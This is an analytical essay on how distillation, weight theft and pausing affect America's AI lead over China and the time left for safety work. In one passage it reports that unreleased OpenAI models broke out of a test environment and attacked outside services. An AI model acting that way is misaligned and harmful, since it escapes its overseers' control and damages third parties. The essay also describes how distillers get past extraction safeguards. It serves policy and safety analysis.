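The 6.5-month estimate comes mainly from DeepSeek's own distillation experiments with R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. ChinaTalk calls this evidence useful but scarce. Converting the gain in test scores from distillation into months requires a judgement about how much ordinary training would have produced the same gain. The estimate may be too high because DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could see all of its reasoning, whereas a Chinese company copying Claude has had less to work with. On the other hand, DeepSeek's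 experiments may not capture what companies have since gained from copying how American models carry out long coding tasks.

Fist and colleagues give different figures in the institute's August 2026 report. They put the American compute advantage at about ten times and the current lead at about eight months. Citing "a US industry estimate", they write that countering distillation could add about seven more months.

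| | Reported by ChinaTalk | Fist and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| American compute advantage | about 16 times | about 10 times |
| Lead without distillation | about 13 months | about 15 months (8 + 7) |
| Time distillation wins back | about 6.5 months | about 7 months |
| Lead that remains | about 6.5 months | about 8 months |
| Basis of the distillation figure | DeepSeek's R1 experiments | an industry estimate |

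In both versions distillation removes about half of the lead. But the version with the smaller compute advantage has the longer lead, when it should have the shorter one, so the two must use different conversions from compute to months. The conversion affects the estimate of how much time copying saved. At 3.25 months per doubling, a tenfold compute advantage would give a lead of about 11 months. If the actual gap is 6.5 months, all forms of copying together would have saved a little over four months.

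Other estimates are close to the institute's, though not all are independent of it. Saif Khan, who co-wrote the August report, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. Bahrad Sokhansanj is more doubtful, and in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they bring in new restrictions.

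ChinaTalk suspects that following the leader saves China somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only part of what a follower gains. For example, if one of two otherwise identical companies waits a few months and buys the same training material for a tenth of the price, it gets the same result and can spend the savings on something else. Secrets and stolen weights would add to these gains.

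However, the institute's figures leave little room for these extra gains. If compute alone would put China 13 months behind and distillation recovers 6.5 of them, the remainder already matches the observed gap of about 6.5 months. If theft has saved China another two months, then either the estimate for distillation is too high or something else has set China back about two months. For instance, Chinese companies might learn less per chip because they can run fewer experiments. Every number could be off by several months, so a gain of two or three months from theft could go unnoticed.

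If the American companies slowed down together and kept a three-month margin over China, a 13-month lead would give them ten months to spend on safety, and a 6.5-month lead would give them three and a half. A company slowing down alone would still be limited by its American rivals.

### What the companies have counted

Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 accounts. The Chinese developer MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on coding by AI agents. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI reported Chinese actors were trying to recreate its whole process for training models.

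Anthropic's September report gave a much larger figure. It said five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk puts Alibaba's campaign at 151 million exchanges, mostly aimed at software engineering and long tasks. If the 180 million includes those exchanges, Alibaba accounted for about four-fifths of the total. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. The Korea Times report on the accusation gave no count.

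The rise from 16 million to 180 million may be partly due to increased detection. The counts also come from a company that wants Congress to outlaw the practice. Even exact counts can't show how many months the data saved, because an agent may send hundreds of messages to complete one coding task, and a few of them may be worth more than all the others.

The gap didn't shrink in proportion, and most estimates from late 2026 are close to Epoch AI's seven-month average for earlier years. Distillation may have added little, or it may have kept the gap from growing as American progress sped up over the same period. Telling which is right would require knowing what Chinese models would have scored without the copied data, and nobody has trained a pair of large models, one with that data and one without, to find out.

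Kimi K3 is also hard to interpret. In a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, Chris McGuire cited the White House's statement that Moonshot had trained it on banned American chips in Thailand and on data illicitly obtained from American companies. If that is right, the model benefited from two of the three routes on CNAS's list, and its test scores don't show how much each contributed.

### What the countermeasures have done

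American companies started making distillation much harder in the second half of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI closed a loophole, discovered in August, that had let Chinese companies see their models' reasoning. According to ChinaTalk, both companies now hide the full reasoning and use classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests) to detect extraction attempts. They also check any reasoning that customers send back to the model. Anthropic has begun charging for requests that Claude refuses because it detects an extraction attempt.

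Anthropic says early evidence shows a fall of 90 to 99 per cent in the data distillers collect. It may lose 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue as a result, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now do so in less than 1 per cent. OpenAI's figure covers one method of attack. Anthropic's covers the amount of data taken, but a company can't count data taken by methods it hasn't detected.

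A 90 per cent cut to 180 million messages would leave 18 million, which is more than Anthropic reported in February. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.8 million. Anthropic's range covers both, and the difference probably matters a great deal to a Chinese developer.

Attackers can also get around the new defences, and Anthropic expects them to find more ways to do so. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through overseas proxies, some of which sell their users' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved dramatically. Hiding the reasoning also does less to protect coding, because a developer can see each action Claude takes when it edits a file or runs a test on their computer,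 and a copier can train on the sequence. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, and that governments may need broader policies.

The effect on Chinese models is still unclear. By late November, Tom's Hardware was citing reports that DeepSeek was struggling with the hidden reasoning and that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had pushed back its releases. But the reported reason for Zhipu's delay was a shortage of advanced chips, and Washington had tightened the rules on renting them at about the same time. If the gap grows to nine months, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase came from the chip rules and how much from the end of easy distillation.

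Stopping distillation would make stolen weights more valuable. While the best Chinese company is 6.5 months behind, stealing the leader's newest released model saves it at most 6.5 months. If it fell 13 months behind without distillation, the same theft would save it up to 13 months. China would then have more reason to steal weights, and American companies that had planned their safety work around the longer lead would have more to lose.

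## A worked example with stolen weights

There is no confirmed theft to study, so any estimate of how many months a theft would use up has to start from an imagined case. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), described one in a thread on the forum LessWrong, where he posts in a personal capacity as tlevin. His numbers are guesses, but he gives enough of them to calculate with.

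Developer X, which could be a company or a country, has a model named Agent-GPT-7 that can automate 90 per cent of the tasks in AI research. At full speed, X can use it to train a significantly better model, Agent-GPT-8, in four months. Another four months would produce Agent-GPT-9, which Levin describes as basically superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. Rival Y has a fifth of X's compute. Levin assumes that Y therefore works at a fifth of X's speed, so each step would take Y 20 months.

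Y gets hold of Agent-GPT-7's weights. Levin thinks Y would have needed about 18 months to build a similar system without them, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 12 and 24 months. X and Y are each very afraid that the other will reach superintelligence first, and neither can check whether the other is keeping a promise to spend half its compute on safety. Levin wants X to have time for safety work, for negotiating with Y and perhaps for developing ways to check such promises.

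### The general rule

Three numbers are enough to work out X's slack:

- D is the number of months X needs, at full speed, to get from its current model to superintelligence.
- k is Y's speed as a fraction of X's.
- R is the number of months Y needs to build a model like X's current one without stealing it.

After a theft, both developers start from the same model. X needs D months and Y needs D/k. If X keeps no margin, its slack is the difference:

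slack after theft = D/k − D

Without the theft, Y must spend R months building the model before it can start on the same steps:

slack without theft = R + D/k − D

The difference between the two is R. Because of the theft, X loses exactly the time Y would have needed to build the model itself, however fast or slow Y is.

In Levin's scenario, D is 8, k is 0.2 and R is 18. Y needs 40 months after a theft, so X has 32 months of slack. Without the theft, Y would need 58 months and X would have 50 months of slack. The theft removes 18 months of slack, but the remaining 32 are far more than anyone quoted so far has proposed spending on safety. X could run at a quarter of its full speed and finish in 32 months, eight months before Y.

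Now suppose Y works at 80 per cent of X's speed. Y needs ten months after a theft, which leaves X two months of slack. Without the theft, Y needs 28 months and X has 20 months of slack. The theft again removes 18 months of slack, but this time that is nearly all of it. The table gives the results for other speeds, keeping D at 8 and R at 18.

| Y's speed relative to X | Slack after theft (months) | Slack without theft (months) | Share of slack lost |
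|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 90 | 20% |
| 20% | 32 | 50 | 36% |
| 50% | 8 | 26 | 69% |
| 80% | 2 | 20 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | 18 | 100% |

How much the loss matters depends on how long X wants to spend. If X wants ten extra months for testing and alignment, it can still have them after a theft as long as Y works at less than about 44 per cent of X's speed (8 divided by 18). Above that speed, X would have the ten months without the theft but not with it.

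The effect of a theft also depends on how long X still needs to reach superintelligence. If X needed only four months, it would have 34 months of slack without a theft and 16 after a theft by the slow rival, a loss of more than half. If it needed 16 months, its slack would fall from 82 months to 64, a loss of about 22%. Levin accepts this point, writing that theft matters less if getting from an automated researcher to a catastrophically dangerous AI takes a great deal of compute.

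### Planning for the worst case

Levin asks how much time X could be *confident* of having, rather than relying on the central numbers. His answer is 17 months without the theft and 5 months with it.

To get there, Levin starts from X's estimate, again with 80 per cent confidence, that each of its own steps will take two to eight months. An outsider knows less, so its range is wider, from one to 16 months. X multiplies this range by five because Y has less compute, and so expects each of Y's steps to take five to 80 months. Levin takes the low end, five months, as the time X can count on after a theft. Without the theft, he adds 12 months, the low end of Y's time to build the model, and gets 17. X could then put half its compute into alignment and still finish in 16 months.

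But five to 80 months is the range for one step, and Y needs two. Levin makes the same mistake in the other direction when he says Y expects X to reach superintelligence in one to 16 months, which is also the range for one step.

Doubling the range gives ten to 160 months for Y's two steps, which is right if the same causes would make both steps fast or both slow. If the steps vary independently, they are unlikely to both be very fast, so the low end is higher. Fitting a bell curve to the logarithm of Levin's range for one step puts the low end for two independent steps at about 18 months. In the table below, X's slack is the time until Y finishes, minus the eight months X expects to need.

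| How X counts Y's steps | Y's earliest finish, after theft | Y's earliest finish, without theft | X's slack, after theft | X's slack, without theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, as Levin does | 5 months | 17 months | −3 months | 9 months |
| Two steps, both fast | 10 months | 22 months | 2 months | 14 months |
| Two independent steps | 18 months | 30 months | 10 months | 22 months |

X loses 12 months to the theft in every row, because it is planning on the shortest replication time, but its position afterwards varies. On Levin's count, Y might win by three months even if X never slowed down, which is why he thinks it "easily possible" that Y wins. Counting both steps, a cautious X is still ahead after the theft, with two months to spare or perhaps ten. Levin's conclusion that the theft takes most of a cautious leader's time holds in the second row, where X loses 12 of 14 months, but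 is weaker in the third.

A worst case in which a rival with a fifth of the speed nearly wins is also odd, because Y needs the same two steps as X, and any step that is easy for Y is easy for X too. As long as k is 0.2 and X works at full speed, Y can't overtake it, whatever the steps require. Even if X's steps take only two months each, the bottom of its range, Y needs 20 months and X has 16 months of slack after the theft.

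If X needs eight months to finish, Y must work at 80 per cent of X's speed to finish in ten. The main danger in the worst case is therefore that X is wrong about Y's speed, perhaps because Y has hidden chips or better methods. On these numbers, learning for certain that Y was five times slower would give X about 14 more months of usable slack (16 instead of two), and preventing the theft would give it 12 more. An accurate count of Y's chips would therefore help a cautious leader about as much as good security.

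### Does a fifth of the compute mean a fifth of the speed?

A developer with a fifth of the research effort probably keeps more than a fifth of the speed, and the 32-month figure depends heavily on how speed scales with effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the usual reason: when many researchers work in parallel, they partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

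Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace. Speed is then proportional to the square root of compute, so a rival with a fifth of the compute moves at about 45 per cent of the leader's speed. In Levin's scenario, Y would need about 18 months after a theft instead of 40, and X's slack would be about ten months after a theft and 28 without one. With the tenfold American advantage that Fist and colleagues estimated, X would have 72 months of slack after a theft if speed were proportional to compute, but only 17 under the square-root rule.

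Gan also lets compute grow, doubling every six months, and this changes the rule itself. Research capacity then doubles every 12 months. In his own example, a developer takes 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, and halving its research compute delays its arrival only to 22.1 months, because by then it has many more chips. His equation for arrival times can be applied to Levin's scenario, if the compute of both developers grows at that rate. Y's arrival time T after a theft satisfies

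2^(T/12) = 1 + √5 × (2^(8/12) − 1)

The √5 comes from Y having a fifth of X's compute, and the 8 is the number of months X needs at full speed. T is about 14.5 months, so X can delay its finishing date by about 6.5 months. It could pause training for longer, about nine months, because its compute would keep growing during the pause.

Without the theft, Y starts on the two steps 18 months later, when its research capacity has grown almost threefold. It finishes after about 24.6 months, which gives X about 16.6 months of slack. The theft therefore reduces X's slack by about ten months, not 18. The simple rule holds only if Y would work no faster later than it does today. When compute is growing quickly, a thief would have made up some of the saved time anyway.

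All this depends on the square root, which Gan assumes and doesn't measure. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated whether research labour can replace compute, and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour and compute were strong substitutes. If that is right, Y might make up for its missing chips with more people, and k would be well above Y's share of compute. The second model, which allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, found that they were strong complements, so extra labour achieved little without extra compute. In that case, Levin's proportional figure could be more accurate.

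*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives reasons for doubt on both sides. Researchers might get around a shortage of compute by extrapolating better from small experiments, which would help Y. But some improvements in method help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, gives large gains in big training runs and relatively small gains in small ones. A thief with few chips would get less out of such a method than the developer that invented it.

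### A second theft, and the leaks in between

Levin's scenario has one theft, and the rule accounts for only one. But if Y can steal Agent-GPT-7, it may be able to steal Agent-GPT-8 too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Suppose X works at full speed until it finishes Agent-GPT-8 in month four, planning to save its slack for the last and most dangerous step. Y steals the model when X finishes it. The last step then takes Y 20 months and X four, so X has 16 months of slack for it.

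In that case the first theft made no difference. The second file replaced everything Y had built from the first, so Y would have finished in month 24 even if it had never taken Agent-GPT-7. To keep the 18 months that security is supposed to give it, X would have to protect every model from Agent-GPT-7 onwards, because protecting only that one would gain it almost nothing.

Leaks smaller than a theft of weights also help a follower. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a flow of ideas from leader to follower that grows with the gap between them. For a follower six months behind, this flow supplies 81 per cent of its initial progress. Gan derives that share from assumed catch-up times, so it isn't evidence about real companies. But the model shows why k may not stay constant after a theft. The theft puts Y level with X, so at first Y has nothing to learn from X. As X pulls ahead, the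 flow starts again and Y speeds up.

### Better algorithms

Levin doesn't count any gains from better algorithms, for either side, beyond those already included in his four-month steps. Another participant in the thread objected that a model this good at research would quickly find ways to cut the cost of training, and perhaps to build a much smaller model with the same abilities.

The leader loses slack even if both sides make the same gains. If new methods halve the time for every remaining step, X needs four months and Y needs 20, so X's slack after a theft falls from 32 months to 16. If only Y makes the gain, because it finds something X has missed, it finishes in 20 months while X still needs eight, and the slack falls to 12. X would gain slack if it found something Y didn't and could keep the method secret. The participants also disagreed about whether better security would make the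 race worse, but both developers' full speeds are fixed in this example.

### How long the rival would need without stealing

Theft reduces X's slack by R, or by somewhat less when compute is growing, so the choice of 18 months for R matters as much as anything else in the example. Eighteen months is nearly three times the gap between American and Chinese models, which trail by about six and a half months. If R were six and a half months, the theft in Levin's central case would reduce X's slack from 38.5 months to 32, or by about a sixth. But the published gaps measure past leads, and a leader whose model had just begun to speed up its research could be further ahead than they suggest.

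R also depends on k. A rival working at 80 per cent of the leader's speed would need less time to build the model than one working at 20 per cent. If 18 months is right for the slow rival, the job is 3.6 months of work at X's speed, and the fast rival could do it in 4.5 months. Its theft would then reduce X's slack from 6.5 months to 2. The theft would still remove more than two-thirds of X's slack, but the table's figure of 20 months without theft was too high.

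Finally, the thief is X's only rival in Levin's scenario. In *AI 2027* the other companies start out three to nine months behind OpenBrain. If a third developer, Z, starts three months behind X, steals nothing and works at 80 per cent of X's speed, it finishes in month 13, which leaves X five months of slack before any theft. If Y works at a fifth of X's speed, stealing the weights moves its finish from month 58 to month 40, and X still has five months of slack. If Y is as fast as Z, the theft moves its finish from month 28 to month ten, and X's slack falls to two months. X then loses three months of slack to the theft, compared with the 18 it would lose if Z did not exist.

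## What followers do when the leader slows down

In Levin's example, the rival works at a fixed speed, whatever the leader does. People who argue against slowing down usually also assume that this speed equals the leader's current speed. Each month the leader spends on caution would then shorten its lead by a month, which is why David Sacks could say that "every month counts".

It is fair to assume that a follower that does its own research with about as many chips as the leader would keep its pace when the leader slows down. But Chinese developers have far fewer chips, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* argues that they could not keep up without American help. If so, they would have less to copy when American developers slowed down, and would slow down too.

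ChinaTalk calls this kind of help "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind one another to save energy. The term covers distillation, theft, published research, gossip and cheaper training data.

### The cost of a pause

Suppose the follower would advance at a fraction g of the leader's normal speed without any drafting. If the leader stops for d months, its lead shrinks by g × d months. The table assumes the leader starts 6.5 months ahead and wants to keep a three-month margin.

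| | g = 1 (no dependence) | g = 0.8 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead lost in a three-month pause | 3 months | 2.4 months | 1.5 months |
| Lead lost in a six-month pause | 6 months | 4.8 months | 3 months |
| Longest pause that keeps the margin | 3.5 months | 4.4 months | 7 months |
| Time until the follower draws level | 6.5 months | 8.1 months | 13 months |

Two published estimates suggest that g is near 0.5 for China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the raw American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which makes g between a third and two-thirds. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind now and 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't draft. If China would need 13 months on its own to reach today's American level, it would be covering a 6.5-month gap at half speed. AI Futures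 gives no calculation for its one-year estimate, and ChinaTalk's figure relies on the Institute for Progress estimate, which has little evidence behind it.

The formula also assumes that drafting ends on the day the pause begins. In practice the leader's existing models would stay on sale, and a follower 6.5 months behind would still have 6.5 months of progress to copy. It would slow down only as it ran out of things to learn. One way to represent this is to let the help from drafting shrink in proportion to the gap:

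follower's speed = g + (1 − g) × (gap in months ÷ 6.5)

The follower moves at the leader's normal speed when the gap is 6.5 months and slows to g as the gap closes to zero. If g is 0.2 of the leader's normal speed, the follower catches up after 13 months, as it would at a constant half speed. But the leader loses 2.5 months of lead in a three-month pause instead of 1.5, and 4.2 months in a six-month pause instead of three. Its lead falls to three months after a pause of about 4.6 months instead of seven. So even if "about a year to catch up" is right, the leader could lose nearly a month of lead for each month of a short pause. It would lose less if it cut off access to its models when it paused.

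None of this helps a company that pauses alone. Its American rivals have similar numbers of chips and do their own research, so g is close to 1 for them. They are also only two to four months behind.

### What happened when copying became harder

The leading American companies have never all paused at the same time, so nobody has seen how Chinese developers would respond. The closest evidence comes from the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder.

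Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. An unnamed source in a Reuters report published by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The same source says new American limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Those limits took effect only on 19 November, and companies that already rent chips to Chinese developers have until February 2027 to get permission. The missed date is therefore better evidence about distillation than any later delay will be.

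Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to another unnamed source. The slowdown would be due to a lack of chips.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the distillation safeguards to take effect sooner than the chip shortage. He expects the safeguards to affect smaller updates, because developers use copied data in the later stages of training. A chip shortage hurts the very large initial training runs that flagship models need. Z.ai's experience doesn't fit this neatly, because it released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, in late November and its flagship was the model that ran late.

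Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. MTS Live's *America First* suggests that slowing American models might be enough to slow progress everywhere, but admits that this is speculation. It calls for measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the publicly available capabilities of American models. That share would be roughly 1 − g, and nobody has measured it.

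Followers can also become less dependent on the leader. ChatGPT's success persuaded DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to bet on language models, according to AI Under Heaven, but by 2024 he was already warning that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original. A long American pause would give Chinese companies a strong reason to do more of their own research, and g would rise. Lawfare gives the example of OpenAI, which was a small lab when Google published the transformer in 2017 and used it to overtake Google. Unlike Chinese companies, though, OpenAI didn't have to work around export controls.

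### Rules on testing and limits on compute

Most of the safety rules that American legislators have considered ask for much less than a pause. They require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander guesses that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, against at least $25 billion to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that 1 per cent of training costs was more realistic, counting staff, complexity and delay. He adds another 1 per cent for the next round of rules.

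By his figures, the rules would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. He equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years of lead, so the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days. Even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, they would shorten it by no more than about two months.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities. A December 2026 ChinaTalk article considers two ways for the United States to do this without China's agreement. It could limit research inputs, by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate research, or it could hold back finished models for longer. According to the article, limits on research would likely use up "a chunk of the US lead" but probably not all of it.

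Its main reason is that each step up in capability needs several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up half its compute falls back by much less than half. The Institute for Progress figures allow a rough check. They put the lead at 13 months before distillation, or about 3.25 months for each doubling of compute. If American companies halved the compute they use for research, that lead would shrink to 9.75 months. If distillation still closed half of it, the lead after distillation would fall from 6.5 months to 4.9. If distillation instead closed a fixed 6.5 months, the remaining lead would fall to 3.25.

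A fivefold cut would shorten the lead by about 7.5 months, before counting distillation. If distillation then closed half of the remaining gap, the lead would be 2.7 months, but if it closed a fixed 6.5 months, China would be a month ahead.

AI Futures proposes a cut about that large. Companies would have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 per cent for building better models. AI Futures assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent would, so a company that now spends half its compute on new models would in effect spend a tenth. It wants these limits to begin when AI can fully automate software engineering. It regards a slowdown by the United States alone as temporary, and American companies could speed up again if China were about to take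 the lead.

AI Futures acknowledges that its proposed constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when extra time is worth less than it would be later. An alternative rule would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Progress would be faster at first than under the cap, and slower once the models became dangerous. But Chinese developers, 6.5 months behind and free to use their newest models, would be doing research with better AI than American companies were allowed to use. The American companies would still have more chips to run their AI on.

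### How much speed the leader can give up

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic than AI Futures. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is a lead of several years in compute, about nine to one, rather than a few months in research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. This is close to the square-root rule that Gan assumes. On those numbers, the American company could match the Chinese company's pace with less than a third of its own compute.

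The leader could then stay level, or pull ahead slowly, while using most of its chips for customers or safety work. AI Futures expects a slowdown by the United States alone to gain about a year at most. The two differ partly because Parrack asks how fast each side would move with the compute it has, while AI Futures estimates how long China would need if the Americans stopped completely.

Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow the United States much overall. By late October 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks, though nobody can say how many.

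Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute while the United States doesn't. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written to defend the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts that a single Chinese project will gather 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, while the leading American company will have 15 to 20 per cent. With only 1.5 to two times as much compute, the American company would do research 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast by the square-root rule. It could give up between a third and a half of its compute before the Chinese project matched its speed.

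There is a separate dispute over whether the United States could organise a slowdown by itself. ChinaTalk thinks its analysis strengthens the case for regulating without a treaty. AI Futures says Washington could now require American companies to pace their development with little preparation, starting with a temporary ban on improving frontier models.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, is much warier of a ban. In March 2026 he subtitled a post in *Threading the Needle* "‘Pausing AI’ is bad policy and worse politics", but by August, in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he was arguing that a coordinated slowdown might work. Leicht and Singer (2026) write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that companies would need an agreed definition of pacing, a way to check that everyone was complying, and government support. Leicht warns that if one major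 developer refuses, almost as much risk remains. Beijing has dismissed American calls for pacing as "fearmongering", but Singer thinks its position may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

### Delaying releases instead

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep building models at full speed but test them longer before release. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it, because Chinese developers would have older models to learn from. If drafting is worth about six months to Chinese developers, and American companies hold each model for an extra six, Chinese developers lose about six months of fresh material.

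On the same figures, if Chinese models stay 6.5 months behind the models American companies sell, an extra six-month delay before release would leave them 12.5 months behind the best model inside an American company. That lag would stop growing at about 13 months, which is where compute alone would put Chinese models. With a ten-month delay, they would still be about 13 months behind the best internal model, but only three months behind the models American customers could buy.

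The delay would look worse than it was. For the first few months, no new American models would appear while Chinese ones kept improving, and news outlets would report that China was catching up. Politicians who think that every month counts might respond by ending the delay.

ChinaTalk adds several caveats. Capabilities keep growing inside the companies while releases are delayed, so a delay isn't pacing. American developers would lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones. A delay would also achieve less if the new safeguards had already stopped most distillation when it began, because Chinese companies would then be learning less from American models.

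A release delay also doesn't protect anyone from a model that is dangerous while its developer is testing it. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The institute also worries that a company with much better models than the public has could gain too much power. AI Futures favours the nine-month rule partly because it would probably have the opposite effect from a release delay, giving the public each model before its developer could use it for AI research.

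### What a thief can still take

When a developer holds a model back for testing, outsiders can't distil it, but the finished weights are still on the developer's servers. A spy who can reach the weights gets the whole model, so theft is the main way left to copy it during a release delay.

Theft is also worth more when the leader delays a release, because it closes a wider gap. If a six-month delay has widened the true gap from 6.5 months to 12.5, stealing the best American model saves Chinese developers up to 12.5 months. They could run the model before any American customer could, without the safeguards that the delay was meant to perfect. A withheld model may be easier to guard because it can run in fewer data centres than one that serves millions of people, but the developer's own staff still need to use it.

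A company that pauses before training its next model has no new weights to lose. The only model a thief can take is the current one, which the follower may already be copying. Theft of unpublished methods still matters during such a pause, because those methods let the follower keep making progress when it would otherwise run short of ideas. If stolen methods raised g, the months of lead lost per month of pause, from 0.5 to 0.8, a six-month pause would shorten the lead by 4.8 months instead of three.

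Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND report's judgement that the companies are not on track to withstand a state's spies. AI Futures similarly argues that if American companies hurry to superhuman AI with their present security, China may get it immediately afterwards. It adds that slowing down while improving security as fast as possible could leave the United States with a larger lead when it gets there than racing would.

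For example, suppose a developer is 6.5 months ahead and could finish a dangerous model in 12 months, but needs 18 months to make its servers safe from state spies. If it goes ahead at full speed, it may lose the whole lead to theft. If it first pauses for six months, and the follower moves at half speed during the pause, the developer finishes in month 18 with a lead of 3.5 months and servers that can protect the model. If the security work falls behind schedule, the model can still be stolen and the pause will have gained the developer nothing.

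## Whether a protected lead makes developers careful or fast

A leader can spend spare months securing its servers and testing its model, or it can keep racing. The calculations so far show how many months it could spare, but not whether it would spend them on safety. People who argue that theft uses up time for safety usually assume that a short lead makes a developer hurry and a long, well-guarded one lets it be careful. Economists and philosophers have built several models of such races, and two researchers have paid people to play one as a game. The results differ, mainly because the models differ on what rivals can see and whether they can respond.

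### A lead as a safety budget

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model, "Racing to the Precipice", in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build a world-changing AI. According to the restatement in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go if it took no precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, which would leave every team with nothing.

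Suppose one of two teams is 0.3 ahead, and both think losing is no better than disaster. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win by choosing anything below 0.2, and it prefers a small chance of a safe victory to certain defeat. If the leader chooses 0.3, the follower can't pass it even by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. If spies cut the gap to 0.15, the chance of disaster rises to 85 per cent.

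The same lead allows more safety if losing is less bad. If a safe defeat is worth half as much as a safe victory, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3. In general, its safety level equals the gap divided by the share of the prize's value that a loser misses, up to a maximum of 1.

This strongly supports the claim that theft uses up time for safety, but much of that support comes from how the model is set up. In the model, a team gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so the leader has no use for its lead except safety.

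In the model, letting rivals see each other's progress can also make the race more dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises this result as an information hazard, in which teams that know too much about a rival's progress skimp on safety.

In the two-team case, suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and losing is again as bad as disaster. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals the gap between them, which averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Without this information, a team can't tell whether reducing safety will change who wins, but a follower that knows the gap can work out exactly how much safety it must give up to overtake the leader, and the leader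 has to allow for that.

Espionage therefore does harm twice in this model, by shrinking the gap and by revealing it.

### Rivals that can respond

Each team in Armstrong's model chooses once, but real companies can change their plans and react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed) and can change it at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is less than one. When the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk tends to grow with the gap. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own technology improves and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's improves.

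Fudenberg and Koh reduce the danger to a single number, the constant disaster rate that would make racing as profitable as it actually is. The result depends on where that number falls:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), two level firms can't keep to the pace of safety, because each gains by racing whatever the other does.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing can both last. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
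- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and permanent racing by both firms can't.

In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. Two firms that are level and both keep pace with safety each get a value of 0.40 per unit of current profit. If both race, each gets about 0.345, so racing lowers each firm's value by about a seventh. But a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races gets 0.345 if it races from the start and 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up, so it races.

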